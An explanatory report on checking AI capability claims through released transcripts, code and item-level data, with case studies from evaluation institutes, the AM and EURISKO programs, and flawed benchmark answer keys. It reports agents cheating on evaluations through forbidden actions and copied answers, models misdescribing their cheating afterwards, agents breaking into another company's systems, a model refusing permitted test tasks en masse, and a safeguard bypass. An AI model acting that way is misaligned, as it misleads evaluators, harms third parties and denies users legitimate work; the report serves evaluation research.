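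The researchers next asked whether a good score meant that an agent was ready for real customers. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer was instructed to push for something the policy forbids. An AI model searched the transcripts of those tasks for agents that gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. The search showed that GPT-4 Turbo gave in much more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Thirteen scripted tasks can't establish how often either model would give in to real customers, but a company choosing between them would still want to know about this difference, which the pass rates didn't show.

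### What the British and American institutes found

UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a much larger review of transcripts. Staff tested nine models from two unnamed developers on 71 cybersecurity tasks, in which the agent has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string called a flag. Each model made ten attempts at each task, producing 6,390 transcripts in total, many of them more than 10,000 words long. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

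UK AISI staff read a sample of failed runs by hand, then counted the patterns they had noticed. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, B4, ran to roughly 800 messages, and 95% of B4's messages in them were variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 typically entered its refusals through the flag-submission tool, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. All of this had counted as failure in the pass rate. UK AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve tasks it had never tried.

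Other models gave up after a while. They declared the task impossible, asked the user for help or, in one case, wrote a long resignation that began "My dearest friend". UK AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, a shorter account of the same work, adds that two agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required a tool call in every turn. Two models hardly used their reasoning mode even though the testers had set it to high. A different prompt or scaffold might have prevented some of these failures.

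The study did not test which ones. Staff ran their AI labeling on only a subset of the transcripts and accepted the labels without fully checking them. The study therefore offers good evidence that B4's score was uninterpretable, but it doesn't provide a corrected score.

By 2026, UK AISI was more worried about agents that broke the rules to succeed. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined tried to cheat on some cyber tasks, meaning they took actions that were out of scope or explicitly forbidden. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. These figures are for attempts, which may not have worked, and they are minimums because the AI monitor that counted the attempts misses some cases.

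When asked afterwards, the models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Asking them was therefore not a reliable substitute for reading the transcripts, so UK AISI has people review transcripts for every capability result it publishes. To its knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results, but this assurance can cover only the kinds of cheating its reviewers would recognize.

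In 2025, Hamin and Edelman searched old transcripts from CAISI in the United States for cases where agents had succeeded by cheating. They found such cases in at least 0.3% of the transcripts for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, and in about the same share for SWE-bench Verified. The figure was 4.8% for CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software flaws. In those cases, agents had produced the required result without exploiting the flaw being tested.

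Most of those percentages are small, but the cases were not spread evenly across models. On Cybench, CAISI identified three solutions that GPT-5 had found online, one that o3 had, and none from the nine other models. An error that benefits only some models can change a ranking even if it barely changes the overall average.

CAISI now runs coding tests entirely offline, and on cyber tests it lets agents install software but visit only approved sites. If agents rarely break the rules, it suggests that evaluators find and discard the affected runs. If violations are common, evaluators can build a check into the scoring so that an agent gains nothing by ignoring the rules.

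### How to read thousands of transcripts

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure that draws on work at UK AISI, CAISI, the nonprofit evaluator METR and elsewhere. Its running example is 400 Cybench runs with unexpectedly low scores.

Analysts start with a question, such as whether the test measured what it was meant to. They then put the records in order, remove incomplete runs and personal information, and read some transcripts themselves. Dubois and colleagues recommend reading a mix of passes and failures, short runs and long ones, plus anything suspicious, such as a success after very few steps or an agent that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. In their example, the analysts found agents that declined to perform key steps, and so narrowed their question to how often agents refused.

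A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few refusals, but models refuse in too many different ways for a keyword search to catch them all. A language model therefore labeled each transcript using a rubric with four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) and persistent refusal.

Models that label transcripts may start doing the task instead of judging it, or report something that isn't in the transcript. Dubois and colleagues advise evaluators to define every category, give examples of what does and doesn't count, and make the model point to the relevant passage. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system with three reviewer models. Each receives the rubric, the transcript, the official mark and the intended solution, and rates its confidence in every label from 1 to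 10. CAISI reports only cases with an average confidence of at least 5. While developing the rubric, it deliberately used overzealous reviewers, because people can discard false alarms but won't see cases that no reviewer flagged.

People then have to check the labels, ideally without seeing the model's verdicts first. Their sample should include transcripts that the model did not flag. The check should measure both precision, the share of flagged cases that are genuine, and recall, the share of genuine cases that the model flagged.

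The published rates vary a lot with the difficulty of the judgment. Dubois and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.998 out of 1 for refusals. But refusals are easy to recognize, and the correct labels came from the researcher doing the analysis. Judging whether a test is fair is harder. In the airline study, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks as faulty, and Kirgis and colleagues agreed about 23 of them, which gives a precision of 66% and a recall of 92%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did a little better, with 73% precision and 96% recall. If the researchers had relied on GPT-5 alone, they would have thrown out 12 sound tasks and kept two faulty ones.

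For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, people checked 31 to 49 runs that a model had flagged on each of three benchmarks, and found precision of 87%, 94% and 100%. They did not measure recall, because looking for missed cases in such long transcripts takes far more work. A report that gives only precision does not show how many cases the model missed.

The last step is to compare the labels with the outcomes, and this comparison is easy to misread. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the presence of a tool error doesn't explain why runs failed, because every successful run contained one, as did 97.7% of failed runs. On the web-search test AssistantBench, agents ran into an obstacle such as a browser crash in 56.4% of failed runs and 2.3% of successful ones. But the rubric applied only to runs that ended without a final answer, which could hardly have succeeded, so the gap doesn't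 show that obstacles caused the failures. Kirgis and colleagues warn against causal claims without an experiment, such as fixing the browser and trying again.

Using a model to read transcripts costs much less in computing than running the tests. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* covers 21,730 runs, which cost about $40,000 and produced 2.5 billion tokens of model calls. Reading all of those tokens once with GPT-5 would cost about $3,100 at the September 2025 price listed in the paper, $1.25 per million input tokens. Refining a rubric takes several passes, though usually over a small part of the data. The time people spend reading and checking is probably the larger expense, but none of these studies estimates its cost.

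### What to release, and to whom

A claimant that decides to release transcripts still has to choose how many, how much of each one, and who gets to see them.

CAISI suggests that releasing a representative subset can preserve much of the benefit while keeping the remaining tasks secret for future tests. A subset works well for finding common problems, such as B4's refusals, but badly for finding rare ones. If 0.3% of runs succeeded by cheating, a random sample of 100 transcripts would include none of them about three times in four. The sample also has to be random, which readers have more reason to believe if someone other than the claimant draws it.

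Redaction lets a claimant publish a transcript without its most sensitive passages. UK AISI did this on a small scale when it quoted a model's resignation message and removed the name of the system the model was attacking. But redaction may also remove evidence. A tool's output may contain a customer's address or the web page from which the agent copied its answer, and readers can't tell which was removed. Marking each cut and stating what kind of material it removed would at least show readers what they can't check.

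Gated access means showing the material only to approved people under agreed conditions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes one set of terms. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. The researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises and received about 1,300 unredacted transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimates that the investigation used about $400,000 worth.

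OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. In return, METR could state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important to the report's conclusions. METR wrote that it had not, except where the report noted otherwise. METR also admits that it made some drafting decisions partly to keep companies willing to invite investigators in. The investigators had much better evidence than the public, who have to rely on the investigators' judgment and on OpenAI's restraint in removing information.

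Kirgis and colleagues expect developers and benchmark creators to resist publication by citing contamination, trade secrets and privacy. Misuse is a further concern for cyber, chemical and biological tests. Each of these objections can be at least partly addressed.

| Reason against release | Proposed remedy | What the remedy leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination: later models may train on the tasks or look up the answers | Encrypt the files, release a subset, or share solutions only on request | People can leak or repost the files, and a subset can miss rare events |
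| Privacy: transcripts of real use may contain personal details | Remove or replace names, addresses and account details | Other details in a long conversation may still identify someone |
| Trade secrets: prompts, tools and model reasoning may help competitors | Give independent evaluators gated access; publish the settings and review method | The company chooses the evaluators and may control what they publish |
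| Misuse: a transcript may contain a working attack or hazardous instructions | Redact the dangerous steps or restrict access to them | The public can't check the part that makes the claim impressive |

To limit contamination, Princeton University encrypts HAL's transcripts and publishes the script that decrypts them. This will stop indiscriminate web scrapers but not a person who wants the files, which seems about right for a public benchmark.

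HAL is the most open of the large projects, with complete records of every model call. Its site now gives a total of 26,597 runs, but the Princeton team has paused adding new models, so the archive has little on the current generation of models. Kirgis and colleagues report that the leaderboards for SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have also begun to publish logs with their results, and they released the transcripts and AI labels from their own check of τ-bench. UK AISI and CAISI have published counts, methods and excerpts from the transcript studies described here. CAISI recommends that evaluators who can't share any transcripts disclose how they configured the test and how they looked for cheating.

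Unlike a private review, a public archive lets outsiders return later with questions that nobody had thought of at the time. When SWE-bench users discovered that agents could find later versions of the code they were supposed to repair, the old logs were already online, so people could work out how much the loophole had affected the leaderboard. A confidential reviewer who had finished months earlier would have had no reason to look for it.

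### Four answers found online

Suppose the company with the 70% claim releases all 50 transcripts, and readers find that in four of the 35 successes, the agent came across a published solution and submitted it. They should check that the agent actually used what it found, because in the AssistantBench runs for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, agents found an official answer eight times and did not use it in at least two of those cases.

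If the agent did copy all four, the transcripts support 31 successes out of 50, or 62%. Someone could instead discard the four tasks and report 31 out of 46, or 67%, because nobody knows whether the agent would have solved them unaided. Rerunning those four without internet access would give a better answer than either calculation. The company could also keep its 70% if it stated plainly that the agent could look up published solutions, but customers with new problems would then find the number much less useful.

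The 15 failures deserve the same scrutiny. If three of them involved a broken tool or a wrong answer key, the company would have a fair case for fixing those tasks and rerunning them.

With four doubtful runs, the choice of rule for counting them changes the score by at most eight percentage points, but with more doubtful runs it can largely determine the result. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated. R&D World reported that the estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR followed its usual rule and counted the cheating attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR published the estimates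 but declined to treat any of them as a robust measurement.

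## Releasing code and the test set-up

A transcript records a past run, but with the code an outsider can run the system again, change one thing at a time and see whether the result recurs. The code also shows how much of the work the programmer did before the run. This is hard to tell from a paper, because authors condense thousands of lines of code into a few pages, and even honest ones leave out details that later turn out to matter.

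### Four parts of a system

A company that calls its agent "open source" may have released only one of four parts: the model weights, the scaffold, the test harness or the grading code.

Model weights are the numbers a model learned in training. Anyone who has them, and enough computing power, can keep running the same model after the developer replaces it. But weights alone won't reproduce an agent's score, because the score also depends on the prompts, tools and retry rules in the scaffold. Outsiders who have the scaffold can see what hints the model received and can run a different model in it. If a much weaker model scores nearly as well, either the scaffold accounts for most of the score or the tasks were easy.

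The test harness determines how long the agent has, what it can reach on the internet and what happens when a tool crashes. The grading code turns the agent's answer into a score, and is usually the easiest part to check. An outsider can give it a blank answer, or a known wrong one, and see whether it passes. The grading code also works on saved answers, so people can recalculate a score without access to the model.

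### AM's discoveries

The classic case of a famous capability claim without code concerns AM (Automated Mathematician), a program that Douglas Lenat completed in 1976 as a doctoral student at Stanford University. Lenat gave AM 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, about what is worth exploring in mathematics. AM kept a list of tasks, such as finding examples of a concept. It repeatedly took the most promising task and applied whichever heuristics fitted it.

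Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, describes how one discovery by the program AM led to another. One heuristic was to study the inverse of interesting functions, which took AM from multiplication to divisors. Another was to look at extreme cases, which led to the numbers with exactly two divisors, the primes. AM also produced a version of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. Lenat told Johnson that AM discovered hundreds of things, about half of them useful. After the first 200 or so, the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%.

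Whether AM "discovered numbers" depends on how one reads its output. Haase (1987) examined the claim in *Discovery Systems* after partly rebuilding AM and its successor from Lenat's descriptions. Lenat supplied a test of whether two lists are equal, and AM loosened it to test only whether they are the same length. A heuristic called CANONIZE then replaced every item in a list with the symbol T, so that any two lists of the same length became identical. Lenat named these rows of Ts "Numbers", and AM went on to define addition and multiplication with them. Haase argues that Lenat supplied the link to the idea of number by choosing that name. Haase admits that this objection may sound merely philosophical, but also objects on practical grounds that CANONIZE could recognize only a handful of patterns, which its author had fixed in advance, and that AM used it only once.

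In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) treated Lenat's program of the same name as an example of a wider problem. Researchers were building impressive programs without stating clearly what made them work, so nobody else could build on the results. Ritchie and Hanna doubted that AM chose its tasks as simply as Lenat had described. Some of the rules in his thesis were also too vague to program. One rule rated a conjecture as interesting if it came up frequently, but didn't define "frequently". These gaps mattered because Lenat credited the heuristics with AM's success. If much of that success came from mechanisms the thesis didn't describe, other researchers would draw the wrong lesson.

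Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), attributed most of this to misunderstanding but conceded that Lenat should have provided the code. The English summaries had left out exceptional cases. Lenat's thesis gave a count of 243 rules, but he later estimated that the program had about 150, some of them very large. While writing their reply, Lenat and Brown also realized that the small routines for deciding whether two concepts were "similar", or whether something happened "not often", contained a lot of mathematical knowledge, though the thesis had covered them in a word or two.

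By then Lenat had an explanation that made AM's success look "much more like a fluke". The program worked by altering short pieces of code in the language LISP. *EURISKO* (1983) explains that LISP is so close to mathematics that a small change to one useful function often produces another useful function. When Lenat applied the same alterations to heuristics, the results were almost always useless.

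With the code, other researchers could have tested that explanation in 1976 by switching off the heuristics and counting the useful concepts that random changes produced. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich later called AM a success but also a methodological failure, because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to find out why it succeeded and failed. This is a little unfair to Lenat, who studied the question for years with a persistence that Haase considers unusual for the field, but hardly anyone else could run the program.

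### EURISKO's fleets

Lenat's next program, EURISKO, could alter its own heuristics as well as its concepts. It became famous through Trillion Credit Squadron, a contest based on the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player designs a fleet of up to 100 warships on an imaginary budget of a trillion credits, and the fleets fight. Lenat entered fleets designed with EURISKO in tournaments on the July 4 weekends of 1981 and 1982, and won both. According to Lenat, nobody connected with the program had played the game before the first tournament.

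Lenat typed in 146 concepts covering the rules and equipment, and supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated battles between versions, compared the winner with the loser, and turned the differences into new design rules. Johnson puts the total at about 10,000 battles. The resulting fleet had 96 ships, 75 of them slow, heavily armored and equipped with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 big ships with one enormous gun each. In a typical first exchange, Lenat lost about 15 ships and the opponent lost five, which was a larger share of the opponent's fleet.

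Some of the advantage came from gaps in the rules. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew cut the number of people aboard to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them a crew of 101, so that the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

Lenat reviewed the results after each night's run, deleting heuristics that seemed wrong and rewarding those that seemed good. He estimated, without any calculation, that he deserved about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. He also credited the program with all the innovative designs, so his 60% presumably refers to entering the rules, choosing among the program's ideas and catching its errors. Readers would learn much more from a log of his morning edits than from this ratio.

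### What the tournaments did and didn't show

Tournaments are useful evidence because other people set the rules and ran the matches, and the opponents were trying to win. The wins are good evidence that the fleets were legal and very strong, but only indirect evidence of who or what designed them.

A hobby magazine also printed the 1981 fleet, so readers can check Lenat's account of it. Lenat's paper mentions one small, fast ship that was almost impossible to hit, but the magazine's list, which the blog post *Note to Self* (2025) reprints, has seven. The blogger also found that Traveller had three national tournaments in 1981, each with a different winner, and no play-off between them. Lenat therefore exaggerated when he said the win made EURISKO the top-ranked player in the United States, although the blogger thinks EURISKO would have beaten the other two winners, whose fleets were conventional.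 The blogger could not find a list of the 1982 fleet.

Skeptics in the online discussion *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* think the wins had more to do with the game than with EURISKO. They argue that the choice of fleet largely decided each battle in advance, so anyone who could simulate thousands of battles would have had a big advantage, whatever software they used. One contributor suspects that even 40% of the credit is too much for EURISKO, since Lenat had a program to promote. Another suggests that Lenat was playing to win, while most of the other players were there for the role-playing.

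EURISKO's defenders reply that Traveller had obsessive, experienced players, and that a newcomer was unlikely to beat them two years in a row unless the program was doing something useful. Having a computer was evidently not enough, because the game's designers had built their own computer model and concluded that about 20 giant ships were best. Blind trial and error would not have worked either, because with about 50 features per ship and roughly ten options for each, a single ship has around 10^50 possible designs.

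The second win is particularly hard to attribute to luck, because the organizers had changed the rules to block the first fleet. Lenat told Johnson that the final version of the rules came out only a week or so before the 1982 tournament. EURISKO had kept a general heuristic from the year before, which was to choose designs that are nearly but not quite extreme. That heuristic quickly led to a ship that filled a key role in the new fleet.

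The defenders are probably right that EURISKO contributed something, but the best evidence for the skeptics comes from Lenat's own paper. The runner-up in 1981 had a similar, less extreme fleet, with heavy armor and few large weapons. If that player designed it by hand, the main idea did not require EURISKO. The program may have mattered more for the fleet's odder features. In one simulation, a tiny lifeboat survived round after round because nothing could hit it, and Lenat put ships like it in the fleet. In the final, Lenat explained to the runner-up how such a ship could hold the line while the others withdrew for repairs, and the runner-up surrendered without a fight.

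To help separate these explanations, someone could give an ordinary search program the same rules, starting fleet and number of simulated battles, and see whether it found an equally good fleet. The online discussion began with a similar proposal. Running EURISKO without Lenat's morning edits would be a better test of how much EURISKO contributed, but nobody else could do that without the code.

Military funding is weak evidence for a particular result, because agencies also fund promising but unproven ideas. The wins reportedly brought Lenat to the attention of DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, which funded much of the later work. But DARPA was already funding Stanford's AI laboratory in the 1970s, well before the wins.

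### What the recovered code has settled

Lenat never published EURISKO's code, and later claimed not to have kept a copy. He was also secretive about his next project, a huge hand-built store of common-sense knowledge. Liu concludes in *Cyc* that after 40 years there is no evidence that the system has general intelligence.

In November 2023, a few months after Lenat's death, a programmer searched for file names that Lenat had printed in the AM thesis, next to a joking invitation to steal the program. White_Flame reported in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that the search led to Lenat's old files in SAILDART, a public archive of material from Stanford's AI laboratory. They included AM, EURISKO and files related to Traveller. A password had protected them until Lenat died. White_Flame describes them as personal files and doesn't mention government secrecy.

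Another programmer soon had EURISKO running with almost no changes. *EURISKO*, by seveno4, gives instructions in less than a page for installing Medley Interlisp, a revived version of the programming environment Lenat used, and then compiling, loading and starting the program. This rules out the most extreme suspicion, that there was no real program behind the stories.

The tournament claims remain unresolved. In *Eurisko lives*, a thread on a Traveller forum, a player wrote that the people working on the code had promised to release the Traveller material later. Neither that thread nor seveno4's instructions describes a rerun that produced a winning fleet. Even with complete files, a rerun might produce a different fleet, because EURISKO's early changes were random and Lenat intervened almost every day.

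The files might still help to divide the credit between Lenat and the program, because EURISKO recorded the creator and creation date of each concept. The entry for energy guns, which Lenat's 1983 paper reproduces, lists Lenat as the creator on June 4, 1981, a month before the first tournament. A saved copy from that July would show which design rules Lenat typed in and which came from the program. These labels would need checking, though, because Johnson describes a heuristic that arose during one run and did nothing except find the most highly rated new concepts and enter its own name as their creator.

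If Lenat had released the code in 1983, other researchers could have run it on the same kind of machine he used and asked him about anything they didn't understand. Today's readers have the code but can no longer ask him.

### One model, two scores

With current systems, the equivalent question is how much the scaffold contributed. Testers can often measure this easily by running the same model on the same tasks with two scaffolds and comparing the scores. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) mentions one such case, in which switching the scaffold to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, changed both performance and cost on CORE-Bench.

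Suppose model A scores 95% on a set of puzzles with a scaffold adapted to it and 70% with the standard scaffold, while model B scores 80% with the standard one. Both of A's scores are genuine, and the 95% shows what it can do with the right support. But a reader who saw only the 95% and the 80% would conclude that A was far ahead, when B is ten points ahead with the standard scaffold. We can't tell from these scores how B would do with a scaffold adapted to it.

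The meaning of the 95% also depends on what the adaptation did. If it only helped the model keep track of a long puzzle, users could expect similar help with other long tasks. If it included advice about these particular puzzles, whoever wrote the advice helped solve them, and the score would be a worse guide to how the model would do on other tasks. Someone who could read the adapted set-up's code would soon know which kind of help it gave.

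OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better in long cyberattack exercises when the scaffold (OpenAI calls it a "harness") used compaction, a way of preserving the relevant information as a run gets longer. Testers who left compaction out would have underestimated the model.

The token budget can matter as much as the scaffold. OpenAI cites an exercise by UK AISI in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still improving at the higher limit. OpenAI also suggests that evaluators who allow repeated attempts consider reporting the expected cost of a success. If each attempt costs $20 and one in ten succeeds, a success costs $200 on average. That would be cheap for a break-in to a company's network, even though a 10% success rate sounds poor.

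### Matching the set-up to the claim

OpenAI sorts claims into three kinds and recommends a different set-up for each. The table below puts its advice into the terms used here.

| Claim | Set-up | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do this type of task | The strongest credible one, with the scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably choose | Scaffold and tools; elicitation advice; effort, tokens, cost and time; why the set-up is a fair stand-in for the claimed ability |
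| System A is better than system B | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with either one shared scaffold or a fixed group of scaffolds chosen beforehand | Tasks, tools, scoring, scaffold and budget; cost or token use; known limitations |
| The system's safeguards can withstand a given attack | The strongest credible attack by the kind of attacker in question | The behavior tested; safeguard settings; method of attack; scaffold; budget |

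In the puzzle example, model A's 95% belongs in the first row and its 70% in the second. OpenAI allows comparisons between systems that each use their own best set-up, if evaluators label them as such. Comparing A's 95% with B's 80% does not qualify, because only A had an adapted scaffold.

The second row also applies when evaluators change their own software. When METR expanded its time-horizon tests and moved them to a new test harness, it reported the change and retested models. Otherwise, a newer model could have appeared better or worse simply because METR had tested it with different software.

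For the third row, OpenAI describes a UK AISI test of GPT-5.5's safeguards. The testers found a way to bypass the safeguards, then built a custom scaffold that applied it automatically throughout a long conversation. A test that used only simple prompts would have supported a much narrower claim about safety. Publishing a scaffold like that one could help attackers, but evaluators can still report the attacker's budget and the safeguard settings.

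The table is sensible, but OpenAI has an interest in how people use it. OpenAI suggests its own coding agent, Codex CLI, as a possible shared scaffold for comparing different companies' models. Codex CLI is open source, so rivals can inspect it, but it may still suit OpenAI's models better than theirs. Testing every model in several companies' scaffolds would be fairer, and the table allows for that. Incentives also vary with the claim, since a developer wants strong elicitation when advertising an ability but may be content with a weak effort when a low score would suggest that its model is safe.

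### What a minimal release contains

OpenAI's advice is about what evaluators should report. An outsider who wants to run the test again needs files as well. For an agent's test score, a useful minimum would be:

- the exact model version, with its date, reasoning setting and active safeguards, since a product name may cover several versions;
- every prompt, including the descriptions of tools that the model receives;
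- the scaffold, test harness and grading code, in the versions that produced the score;
- the limits on tokens, steps, attempts, time and spending;
- the random seeds;
- a container;
- the command that starts the test, and the result it should give.

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. With the same seed, the generator produces the same sequence, so an outsider gets the same selection and order of tasks. A container packages the program with the other software it needs, in the right versions. Without one, an update to a minor component can break a test or change its results without anyone noticing. EURISKO runs today only because volunteers revived the programming environment it depends on.

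Setting a random seed does not guarantee that a commercial model will give the same answers each time, because they can also vary for reasons on the provider's side. Outsiders therefore need to know how much variation to expect. Suppose the company with the 70% claim releases everything on the list, and an outsider's rerun solves 31 of the 50 tasks instead of 35. If the agent had a 70% chance on every task, the gap between two runs would have a standard deviation of about 4.6 tasks, so a difference of four would be unremarkable. In practice, an agent solves some tasks every time and others never, which makes the expected gap smaller. The company could show how much scores vary by running the test several times and publishing the spread.

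If the weights are secret, outsiders can repeat the test only while the provider offers the model. They have to pay the provider for each run and trust that the model behind the name has not changed. They also can't tell whether the provider has added a filter or a hidden instruction since the original test. After the provider withdraws the model, they can run the same scaffold with a newer one, but the result would not show whether the old model could do the task.

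Claimants can prepare for this by saving the agent's answers and publishing them with the grading code. People could then check the grading years later and correct the score if they found a mistake, but they would need the model itself to find out whether it would succeed again or how it would do with a different prompt. A developer could allow such tests by promising to keep the tested version available for a stated period, or by releasing the weights when it retires the model.

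## Releasing evaluation data and item-level results

An outsider who has the evaluation data can check much of a capability claim without running the model. They can judge the quality of the test from its tasks. For example, a working programmer can read the company's 50 tasks and judge whether they would really fill a day and whether they resemble the jobs customers have. Outsiders can use the answer key and grading rules to check the grading, and the item-level results to check the total and see which tasks it depends on.

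### Errors in the answer key

Answer keys for very hard questions contain many mistakes because the experts who write them find the questions hard too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using the company's Codex scaffold and the internet, got 49 of the 50 right.

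Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. The physicists who had supplied those problems then checked them and found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answer was correct every time. The one remaining failure was on a problem that no other agent solved either, and Chandra and colleagues admit that the problem's solution involves some play on the wording. After the final runs, they also found two questions that left a convention open. The answer key now accepts the conventions that the agents happened to choose, so a defensible answer may still be marked wrong if someone repeats the test.

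For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues at Yale University had physicists review six older benchmarks. On the three drawn from public exercises and exams, they examined 152 apparent failures by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and attributed only four to the model. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), while the answer key had √6P/18. The two are equal, but the automatic grader gave the model zero.

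Some of their corrected scores are more convincing than others. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of expert-written problems, the model's average rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. But the number of questions fell from 202 to 116, so its correct answers fell from about 96 to about 91. Almost all of the increase came from removing questions, and the physicists had reviewed only questions that the model failed on every attempt. The result for CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids, is stronger because they repaired 29 of the 50 questions and dropped only one. The score there rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

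For CritPt, another set of research-level problems, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had reported a score of 32.3% on 70 problems. Ansari and colleagues wrote their own solutions to 56 of them and measured a score of 82.6% on those before changing any of the questions. Even if the model had failed all 14 other problems, it would have scored 66% overall. They suspect errors in the original grading but couldn't identify the misgraded answers, because Artificial Analysis does not publish its judgments for each problem and they didn't have access to the official solutions.

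Secrecy can let such errors survive for a long time. FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred difficult mathematics problems, nearly all of them private. Epoch AI, the research institute that created it, rechecked a random sample early on and estimated that about one problem in 20 had an error. Epoch AI later knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems but conservatively assumed 10%. In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that it corrected 135 of the 350 problems that June and removed another 12, or 42% in total. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports Epoch AI's finding that scores rose but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same.

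Epoch AI had used expert reviewers from the start, so review by a second expert is evidently not enough. Reviewers can find suspect answers with little effort by looking at those a strong model disagrees with, but they should also check a sample of the answers marked right.

### Publishing the result of every task

*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023), published in *Science*, was an early and prominent call for item-level results. The Santa Fe Institute summarizes its recommendation as releasing the model's result on every instance so that outsiders can do their own analyses. Burnell told VentureBeat that a 90th-percentile score on the bar exam was not enough to decide whether to trust ChatGPT with legal work. The report on that score didn't show which questions the model had failed, and they might have been the ones that come up every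 day.

Three years later, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) found that evaluators still rarely shared such data. Princeton's HAL leaderboard is among the exceptions, and NIST's draft guidance suggests that evaluators consider sharing item-level data. The 2026 paper also introduces OpenEval, an archive of 10.7 million responses by 444 models to more than 160,000 questions, some of it converted from older collections. Evaluators already have item-level data when they calculate a score, so releasing the data mainly means converting, checking and uploading them.

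One analysis in the paper covers simple logic puzzles from the bAbI benchmark. For example, a model might be told that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, then be asked what Emily fears. When the researchers grouped the questions by which models got them right, the groups largely matched the answers. One group consisted entirely of questions with the answer "sheep", and another almost entirely of questions with the answer "wolf". The scores therefore partly reflected which animal a model tended to name, rather than its ability to reason logically.

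With item-level results, outsiders can also look for faulty questions by picking out those on which stronger models do worse than weaker ones, as Kirgis and colleagues did in the airline study.

Product announcements usually give readers much less information. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, describes how OpenAI changed several scores in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra within hours of publishing it. On Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, OpenAI first gave Anthropic's Fable 5.1 87.8%, then 78%, then 83%. Astra stayed at 97.6%. Tier 4 has 41 private problems, and these percentages match 36, 32, 34 and 40 correct answers. Fable apparently lost credit for four problems and regained it for two, but readers couldn't tell which ones or why.

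OpenAI told Forlini that the changes were fixes meant to give the best estimate of each model's performance, and that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Some of the changes also favored Anthropic. Two Stanford researchers complained that OpenAI's model report didn't give the number of questions in its test of how often Astra makes things up. Without that number, a reader can't estimate how much of a difference is due to chance.

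### The arithmetic of 35 out of 50

Even if the company with the 70% claim has sound tasks and a perfect answer key, its score could be too high by luck. A reader can estimate how much luck could matter from the number of tasks. If a system scores p on n tasks drawn at random from a larger pool, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 70% on 50 tasks, that is √(0.7 × 0.3/50), or about 6.5 percentage points. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors, or 12.7 points, in each direction, from about 57% to 83%. With 500 tasks, the margin would shrink to about four points.

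This simple formula fails near 0% and 100%. For Astra's 49 out of 50, it gives an upper limit of 102%. A better one, the Wilson interval, gives a range from about 90% to just under 100%.

Both formulas assume that the tasks are independent. GLM 5.3, another model that Chandra and colleagues tested, solved fewer physics problems with internet access (21) than without it (26). They trace most of the difference to a set of linked problems, where the model made a sign error early and carried it through the rest. Item-level results let readers see when several failures come from the same mistake.

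Selection can also inflate the score. Suppose the company builds ten variants of its agent, each of which would solve 60% of such tasks in the long run. It tests each variant once on 50 tasks and announces only the best score. The standard error of each score is now √(0.6 × 0.4/50), or 6.9 points. On average, the highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the company can expect to announce 60 + 1.54 × 6.9, or about 71%.

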